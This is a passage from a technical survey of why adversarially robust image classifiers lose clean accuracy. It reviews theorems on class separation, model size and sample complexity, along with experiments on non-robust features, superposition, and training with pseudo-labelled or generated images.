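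All of these bounds have the same weakness as the distance measurements. The best classifier for a fixed set of images can memorise them, so its robust error on them is on average lower than the lowest achievable on new images.

### Allowing for exceptions

A robust classifier doesn't need perfectly separated classes. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a version of the separation theorem that allows exceptions. If each class has a region containing at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If 1% of photographs are ambiguous or mislabelled, they add about 1 percentage point to the robust error, and the result still holds for the rest.

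They also proved a partial converse. If a classifier has robust error of at most δ under an ℓ2 attack of size ε, at least one class must have 1 − δ of its members packed into a tiny volume. Robustly classified points lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. In a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, points deeper than ε fill at most a fraction e^(−nε) of the region. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, rescaled to such a ball, this fraction is about 10⁻²⁴.

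Image classes easily meet this requirement because they fill a far smaller share of the cube of possible images. But a small volume isn't sufficient, because two classes could lie in the same small region.

This also explains why the impossibility theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies only to classes that are spread out. Pal and colleagues give an example on a high-dimensional sphere, with one class packed within a distance of 0.1 of a single point and the other spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the packed class has no upper limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A flat boundary separates the classes with no errors on clean inputs, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can fool it on only a tenth of the packed class and almost none of the other. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding it.

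### Classes that overlap

Some 32-by-32 photographs could be either a cat or a dog, so real classes may overlap. The boundary-distance theorem of Morris and colleagues covers this case. To state it exactly, let $A_0$ be the region that the most accurate possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) assigns to one of two classes, and $A_\varepsilon$ the region that a classifier with the lowest robust error assigns to it. Within any bounded part of the space,

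$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \quad \text{or} \quad d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C\varepsilon \ \text{ if the Bayes boundary is smooth.}$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. The theorem assumes that the densities of the two classes are continuous and that, at every point, at least one class has positive density. It also assumes that, near the Bayes boundary, the more likely class's advantage grows at least in proportion to distance from the boundary. Separated classes violate these assumptions because both classes have zero density in the gap between them.

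The theorem limits how far the boundary moves but does not directly limit how many more images the classifier gets wrong. The two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so relabelling a thin layer there reduces clean accuracy only slightly. If the boundary is smooth, the assumptions imply a reduction of order ε² for small budgets. But in the smooth case the constant C typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the product dε is about 96. No two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the theorem is informative only if the rest of C is below about 0.01. The bound is still much better than an earlier one by Morris and Murray, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), a factor of 0.999 in 3,072 dimensions at the same budget.

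Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension d, roughly as ε^(−3d/2) for a boundary with corners and ε^(−2d) for a smooth one. Even in 40 dimensions, ε = 8/255 would require about 10⁹⁰ samples in the less demanding case. That many samples are enough to guarantee the result, but nobody has shown that training needs them.

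### What trained networks do

Even if a robust classifier exists, a neural network may not be able to represent it. Yang and colleagues checked this by training standard networks on the test images. Under attack, the networks scored 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy of at least 99.99%. These scores show that the architectures can be accurate and robust on the benchmark images at the same time. They don't show that training can find a rule that works on new images, because the networks could memorise the test labels.

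They then trained networks with several methods and tested two explanations for the remaining loss, insufficient smoothness and poor generalisation. To measure smoothness, they searched around each test image for the perturbation that changed the output most relative to its size, and averaged the resulting rates of change. On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 after normal training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. Robust accuracy rose in the same order, from 0% to 43.5% and 48.6%. But smoothness alone isn't enough, since a network trained with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, had an average of 29 but only 21.3% robust accuracy.

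Poor generalisation explains more of the loss. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. The clean accuracy of the normally trained network fell much less, from 100% to 93.8%. So adversarial training found a function that was accurate and robust on the training images but much less so on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

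Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Another method, which adds the clean and adversarial losses, reached 95.2% clean accuracy with dropout, 1.5 points below normal training. On CIFAR-10 the best robust method with dropout was still 7.4 points below normal training. On MNIST a larger network trained with TRADES reached 99.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for normal training, and 98.7% robust accuracy.

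Each result comes from a single training run, and robust accuracy was measured with ten-step PGD. A stronger attack usually lowered it by 1 to 5 points but didn't change the pattern. The experiments suggest that limited data or the training method causes at least part of the loss, but they don't show that either accounts for all of it.

### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed data on which only simple classifiers face a trade-off. Each input has many features equal to +1 or −1, and each feature independently matches the label 51% of the time. With 10,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time. The sum is on average only about 200 away from zero, and an attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can move it by 5,000, so a classifier that uses this sign fails completely.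 If the classifier rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before summing, the attack has no effect and robust accuracy is also about 97.7%.

No linear classifier can do this rounding. Nakkiran proved that among linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, those with lower clean error have higher robust error. Using more features averages out more noise but also gives the attacker more to change.

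A slightly more complex classifier solves this example, but Nakkiran also built an example where robust classification is computationally infeasible. The input is a string of bits plus one extra number. The label is a function of the bits that takes exponential time to compute, and the extra number reveals the label through a difference of only ε. A normal classifier reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker can erase that difference but can't flip the bits, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function. Nakkiran thinks such functions are unlikely in nature, but the example also works with a function that is hard only for networks of a given size.

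*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to separated classes, in reply to Yang and colleagues. A network with roughly Nd parameters can robustly classify N separated training points in d dimensions. But a network may need a number of parameters exponential in d to have low robust error on new points, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead. These worst-case results prove that separation alone doesn't guarantee a robust network of practical size, but photographs may be easier than the worst case.

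### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result about size that applies to nearly all smoothly parametrised models. Fitting n training points takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of dimensions. More exactly, if a model with p parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level allows, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

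$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the data, so it cannot take both values often. The probability that a given function fits all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

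Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain noise, that the weights aren't extremely large, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of the data stay close to their average. Their theorem needs the noise because without it a small model might contain a smooth function that is always right. The theorem also measures fit by squared error on the training points, not by robust accuracy on new ones. The bound doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

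With these reservations, they give an estimate for real images that they call highly speculative. They replace d with a smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For MNIST this gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at around 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet the estimate is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time. If the estimate is right, robust ImageNet models may lose some of their accuracy because they are too small.

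A Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, they proved that a classifier with about n parameters that fits n noisy training points must have a small average distance, and that a large distance requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

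## Experiments on the features that standard training learns

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, normal training usually produces a brittle one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that this happens because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and normal training does not discourage a network from using them.

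They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker has done its worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

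A non-robust feature is useful, but a perturbation within the attacker's budget can make its correlation with the label negative. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features has a correlation of about 0.95 with the label, and the attack changes this to −0.95. The reliable feature x₁ has a lower correlation, 0.90, but the attack only reduces it to 0.84.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the true label, so a predictive feature lowers the loss whether or not it is stable. The loss also keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so learning another predictive feature can still lower the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly.

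### Training on robustified images

If non-robust features cause the brittleness, removing them from the training images should make a normally trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same last-layer features as x in an adversarially trained network. They gave the new image x's label. The new image should contain the patterns that the robust network uses, while any other pattern comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a normally trained network's features. They trained new networks normally on each dataset and tested them on the original test images, with ℓ2 attacks.

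| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Normal, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Normal, images built from the normal network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So changing only the data can make standard training produce a partly robust network. But selecting the features still required adversarial training, and at the usual budget of 0.5 the new network is far less robust than the one it was derived from.

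The experiment also provides little evidence about how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust. Clean accuracy fell by 9.9 points with the robustified images and by 7.6 points with the control images, which kept the non-robust features. Most of the loss may therefore come from the process used to construct the images.

Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the robustness test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). Networks trained on robustified images had 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Data augmentation with random flips and crops raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 8.2% to 19.5%. The network's robustness therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the features in the images.

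### Training on wrong labels

The other experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether non-robust features are enough for useful accuracy on their own. It works like this:

1. Take a training image, say of a cat, and choose a target class at random, say "ship".
2. Perturb the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until a normally trained network classifies it as a ship.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "ship", although it still looks like a cat.
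4. Train a new network normally on these images and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The new network had 63.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet it had 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after training on the original data.

In a harder version, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the same wrong label. A network that learned what cats look like would give that label to clean photographs of cats, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The measured accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the correct class of ordinary images.

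Perturbing an image towards "ship" may add a little robust evidence of a ship, and Goh found that this leakage can account for a little of the accuracy in the random-target version. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful, so not every adversarial example relies on non-robust features.

The results better explain why normal training produces brittle networks than why robust networks lose accuracy. Ignoring non-robust features lowers clean accuracy only if those features contain information about the label that robust features lack. The 63.3% accuracy of a network using only non-robust features doesn't show that they do, because robust features might classify the same images correctly.

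### The same features in self-supervised learning

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the dominant supervised approach to learning. If labels are responsible, methods that pretrain without them might avoid non-robust features. Li and colleagues tested how much non-robust features help three of these methods: contrastive learning (SimCLR), masked image modelling (MAE) and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They pretrained encoders on images whose useful features were either all robust or all non-robust, with the features extracted from supervised networks as before. They then trained a linear probe on each encoder and divided its accuracy by that of a probe on an encoder pretrained on the original images.

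On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept only 31% in the worst case. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Non-robust features kept 64.5% of the accuracy in supervised learning, 14.1% with a diffusion model and 7.4% in contrastive learning. Robust features kept 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not "real" features of the images.

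The comparison favours supervised learning, though, because the features came from supervised networks and the labels used in supervised training match the perturbation. A self-supervised encoder trains on a picture of a cat with a faint pattern added, with nothing to indicate that the pattern matters. Its training may even hide the pattern. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5 in a CIFAR-10 image, 11 times the limit on the perturbation's length, so a diffusion model that trains on noise of this size would have trouble detecting the pattern.

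Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised models, and the results are evidence that labels are not the only cause of such features. Non-robust features from a contrastive encoder gave 60.0% accuracy when another contrastive encoder trained on them, but only 18.7% in supervised learning, so contrastive learning has non-robust features of its own. The evidence is weaker for masked modelling and diffusion, whose non-robust features gave only 22.2% and 31.1% accuracy, respectively, even when the same method trained on them.

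Training without labels on robust features did not produce robust models either. After pretraining on robustified CIFAR-10 images, a contrastive encoder with a linear probe had 0.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and a masked autoencoder had 2.7%.

These results suggest that the training objective affects which brittle features a network learns, but that training without labels doesn't eliminate them. They don't show whether label-free pretraining changes the trade-off, because that would require comparing clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy. The linear probe is also still trained on labels with cross-entropy, so it can give weight to any predictive feature the encoder has learned, including brittle ones.

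### Robust networks become more alike

In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023), Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi found that adversarial training made networks from different training methods more similar, as would be expected if each method has its own brittle features but the robust ones are common to all. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning, and supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images should get similar vectors. They compared the layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when images with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other.

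Networks from different learning methods resembled each other only in the early layers after normal training, but adversarial training made their later layers much more similar too. It also made each network's representations of clean and attacked images more similar, especially near the output when the training attacks were stronger. Ghofrani and colleagues interpret this as convergence towards a universal set of features.

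That fits the idea of shared robust features, but a high CKA score doesn't prove that two networks use the same features. Adversarial training also made the layers within each network more similar to one another, which could raise the scores between networks. If the networks do learn similar features, the choice between supervised and contrastive pretraining may matter less once adversarial training has changed the whole encoder.

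### The bias of gradient descent

Another explanation is that the data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but gradient descent settles on a different one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that this can happen in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They studied two-layer networks and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once such a network fits its training data, its weights converge in direction to a stationary point of

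$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example } i,$$

where $N_\theta(x)$ is the network's output. In other words, training favours small weights that still classify every example with some margin. For a linear classifier, the smallest such weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so one might expect this preference to help robustness.

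Gradient flow can lead to two-layer networks that are much less robust than other networks that fit the same data. Suppose the training inputs have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and are nearly orthogonal to each other. A network with a separate hidden unit for each example can fit them, and changing any of its predictions takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. But if the m examples are split fairly evenly between the classes, gradient flow leads to networks in which a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough. The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on every training example. The theorem requires m to be smaller than roughly d, but in experiments with much larger training sets, the perturbation still changed the networks' predictions on almost all examples.

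Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result to new test examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). Their data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A network with one hidden unit per cluster classifies almost all examples correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Gradient flow also produces a network that classifies almost all examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its prediction.

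We can see why from a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. An input from any cluster aligns with its own centre and is nearly orthogonal to the others, so the classifier labels it correctly. But an attacker can shift the input along all k centre directions at once. With d = 10,000 and 100 orthogonal centres, the centres are 141 apart, yet a perturbation of length 10 is enough to move an input at a centre to the decision boundary. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks have the same weakness, even though they aren't linear.

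Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this distribution, so the failure comes entirely from the training method. It is less clear whether this explains much about photographs, because the proofs cover two-layer networks and idealised clusters, while image classifiers are deep and photographs of different classes are far from orthogonal.

Using fewer labels wouldn't necessarily improve robustness, either. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent on similar data gives each hidden unit an average of several cluster centres, and argues that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade partly attribute poor robustness to incorrect labels. Normally trained networks fit the mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, while robustly trained ones don't fit some of them. But removing the incorrect labels isn't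 enough to make a network robust, and Sanyal and colleagues also blame a bias towards simple decision boundaries.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 512 units has only 512 mutually orthogonal directions, but it can represent more features than that if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then reading feature j from the layer gives

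$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that their contributions add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They trained small linear networks to identify which of k classes had the most evidence in the input, while compressing the information into m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When m equaled k, the classes had orthogonal directions and all 1,000 attacks failed. The theory also explains why attacks on one network often fool another. When correlations in the data made separately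 trained networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the true and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two bottleneck dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so something other than these overlaps must explain most of the structure of those attacks. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

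Gorton and Lewis go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a full image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. They found that sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features, worked better on more robust networks. This suggests that those networks have less superposition, but the measure is indirect.

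They argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up some of the features it could otherwise store. That follows for a network of fixed size, but a larger network could store the same features with less overlap, so the limit would come from the model class rather than the data.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations overlap. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, the sum over all centres is itself a non-robust feature, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that normal training can miss a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. But the explanations imply different effects of network size. The theorems on gradient descent hold at any width, and Vardi and colleagues confirmed in experiments that widening two-layer networks didn't change the size of the perturbation needed. If superposition is the cause,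 widening a network should help by providing more dimensions per feature. Von Berg and colleagues found larger average distances to the decision boundary in wider networks, which fits superposition better but doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy.

The two explanations also differ on which networks an attack should fool. If non-robust features are present in the data, networks trained on the same images should tend to share them, whatever the training method. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion models. This fits superposition if the training method affects how features overlap, but these studies didn't measure the overlaps across training methods. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the wrong-label experiment, suggesting that the perturbations activate combinations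 of useful features that interfere with each other, but they didn't test this.

The predictions about clean accuracy matter most for the trade-off, and these experiments barely test them. If gradient descent causes the trade-off, a better training method could make networks robust without reducing accuracy. If superposition causes it, the loss of accuracy should shrink as networks grow. If non-robust features hold information that robust ones lack, some loss will remain no matter how good the training is or how large the network. Ilyas and colleagues add that a network that discards non-robust features gets less information from each training image, so it should need more images to learn equally well.

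## Sample-size theory and experiments with unlabelled and generated images

If robust networks learn less from each image, the loss of clean accuracy may simply mean that training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more samples than clean accuracy, even on very simple data. Their two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ* and −θ*. The vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A simple learner averages its n labelled samples to estimate θ*:

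$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\hat w^\top x\right).$$

One sample is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget ε requires a number of samples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is tiny. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, no algorithm can exceed about 50% robust accuracy, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

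Suppose that d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 6, and ε = 0.25. Training on one sample then typically gives 99.7% clean accuracy but only about 28% robust accuracy, while training on ten gives more than 99.9% on both. The estimate from one sample is mostly noise. This noise points in a random direction, so it hardly affects the score of an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit it in all 10,000 coordinates at once. Averaging more samples reduces the noise that an attacker can exploit.

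This theorem explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of clean accuracy. A classifier that uses θ* has almost perfect clean and robust accuracy, and the learner loses no clean accuracy as it becomes more robust.

The number of samples needed also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 doesn't, as in Nakkiran's example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is so easy to classify robustly. Adding a rounding step on MNIST greatly reduced the number of training images needed. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving at a smaller training-set size than robust accuracy did.

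### Why unlabelled samples can fill the gap

Most of the extra samples in the Gaussian model don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved this independently. Both used self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labelled samples assigns "pseudo-labels" to the unlabelled ones, and a final classifier is trained on these. Uesato and colleagues showed that one labelled sample and a number of unlabelled samples proportional to ε²√d are enough for 99% robust accuracy.

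Self-training works here even though many pseudo-labels are wrong. A correctly labelled sample adds θ* plus noise to the average, while a wrongly labelled one adds −θ* plus noise. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the average still points along θ* but is a third as long, and its length doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. More unlabelled samples average out the noise.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason. They split robust error much as TRADES does, and point out that one can reduce the part due to unstable predictions without labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) extends the idea beyond Gaussian data by showing how to turn a barely robust learner into a robust one using only unlabelled data, as long as the pseudo-labels contain few mistakes.

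Irrelevant images make self-training less efficient. Carmon and colleagues proved that if only half of the unlabelled samples belong to the two classes, self-training needs twice as many relevant samples, and so four times as many in total. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings where images from outside the target distribution raise robust accuracy even more than images from within it.

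### How correctly labelled data can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, address the loss of clean accuracy directly. They studied linear regression with more coefficients than training points, where many models fit the data perfectly and training picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Their example has three input coordinates, and it works out as follows if the true function is x₁ + x₃:

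1. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest coefficients that fit it are (0, 0, 1).
2. Now add a perturbed version of this point, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both points are (½, ½, 1).
3. The clean error is the sum of the squared mistakes in the coefficients, each weighted by the average square of its coordinate. Suppose these weights are 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. The first model's only mistake is to ignore x₁, so its error is 1. The second model is off by ½ on both coordinates, so its error is (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75.

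The second model is robust, because its prediction no longer changes when an input moves in the direction of the perturbation. Yet its clean error has almost tripled, although the extra target was correct and the true function has no error, clean or robust. In general, if the true coefficients are θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, and the weights are λ₁ and λ₂, the extra point raises clean error exactly when

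$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

The extra point does harm because the training method favours small coefficients. It therefore splits the point's effect evenly between x₁ and x₂, even though errors on x₂ count ten times as much. The harm would disappear if both errors counted equally, or if there were enough training points to determine all three coefficients. This trade-off is therefore due to limited data combined with the training method.

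Robust self-training reduces the damage by using unlabelled inputs. It trains a model normally on the labelled data, uses that model to pseudo-label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a second model robustly on all the data. In the example, many models fit both points and are stable under the perturbation. Robust self-training selects the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the normal model's. The selected model has coefficients (10/11, 1/11, 1) and a clean error of 0.09, far below that of either earlier model. The unlabelled inputs helped by showing that x₂ varies more than x₁.

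Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than normal training. Its robust error also equals its clean error, which is the lowest it could be. This guarantee doesn't carry over to image classifiers, which are nonlinear and have noisy labels.

### Pseudo-labelled photographs

The first large experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used it to select 50,000 new images per class, leaving out any that were close to test images. Robust self-training with these 500,000 images and the TRADES loss gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. TRADES without the extra images gave 84.9% clean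 accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy.

They also tested how much the labels matter, using SVHN, which has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial training on the main set gave 94.7% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images without their labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%. Restoring the true labels raised them only to 97.5% and 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images.

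Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. Adding 32,000 unlabelled ones raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the images had labels. The extra images helped even when nearly half of their pseudo-labels were wrong. Adding 200,000 images from Tiny Images to the full training set raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 85.9% and robust accuracy from 52.6% to 53.4%, measured with a stronger attack than Carmon and colleagues used. But adding 500,000 lowered them to 78.3% and 49.0%, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to less relevant images. Their networks also had low robust accuracy on the training images, and a much deeper network did better, with 86.5% clean and 56.3% robust accuracy. So the size of the network can limit how much extra data helps.

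Raghunathan and colleagues then compared training methods using the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
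| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Stability on extra images, no pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

A fair test of whether more data reduces the trade-off has to give the normally trained model the extra images too. With the extra images, the gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points, and the gap between normal training and TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7 points. Both gaps therefore shrank by about 40%, while robust accuracy rose. In the last row, the extra images were used without pseudo-labels and didn't improve clean accuracy, which suggests that stability alone isn't enough to improve it.

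The trade-off also depends on how the attacker can alter images. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier with 95.7% clean accuracy supplied the pseudo-labels. With 100 million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 88.7% and robust accuracy from 57.1% to 66.1%.

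Gowal and colleagues proved that generated images are sufficient for a network of unlimited size if three conditions hold. The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels must be right on realistic images, the generator must not produce adversarial examples for that classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing any realistic image. The images needn't look real, and blurry ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. For networks of limited size, better generators helped more.

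Clean accuracy didn't always improve. On CIFAR-100, a million generated images raised robust accuracy from 30.0% to 33.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.5%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, while clean accuracy differed by only 0.04 points (68.74% versus 68.78%).

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports larger gains on both measures from using a newer diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, its classifiers reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they reached 75.2% and 42.7%, compared with 63.6% and 34.6% for the best earlier model without outside images.

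These gains complicate the idea that the training sets are too small. The CIFAR-10 generators were trained only on the original 50,000 images, so their output contains no new information about what cats or ships look like. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator and then learns from its images. Adversarial training must therefore have been using the original images inefficiently.

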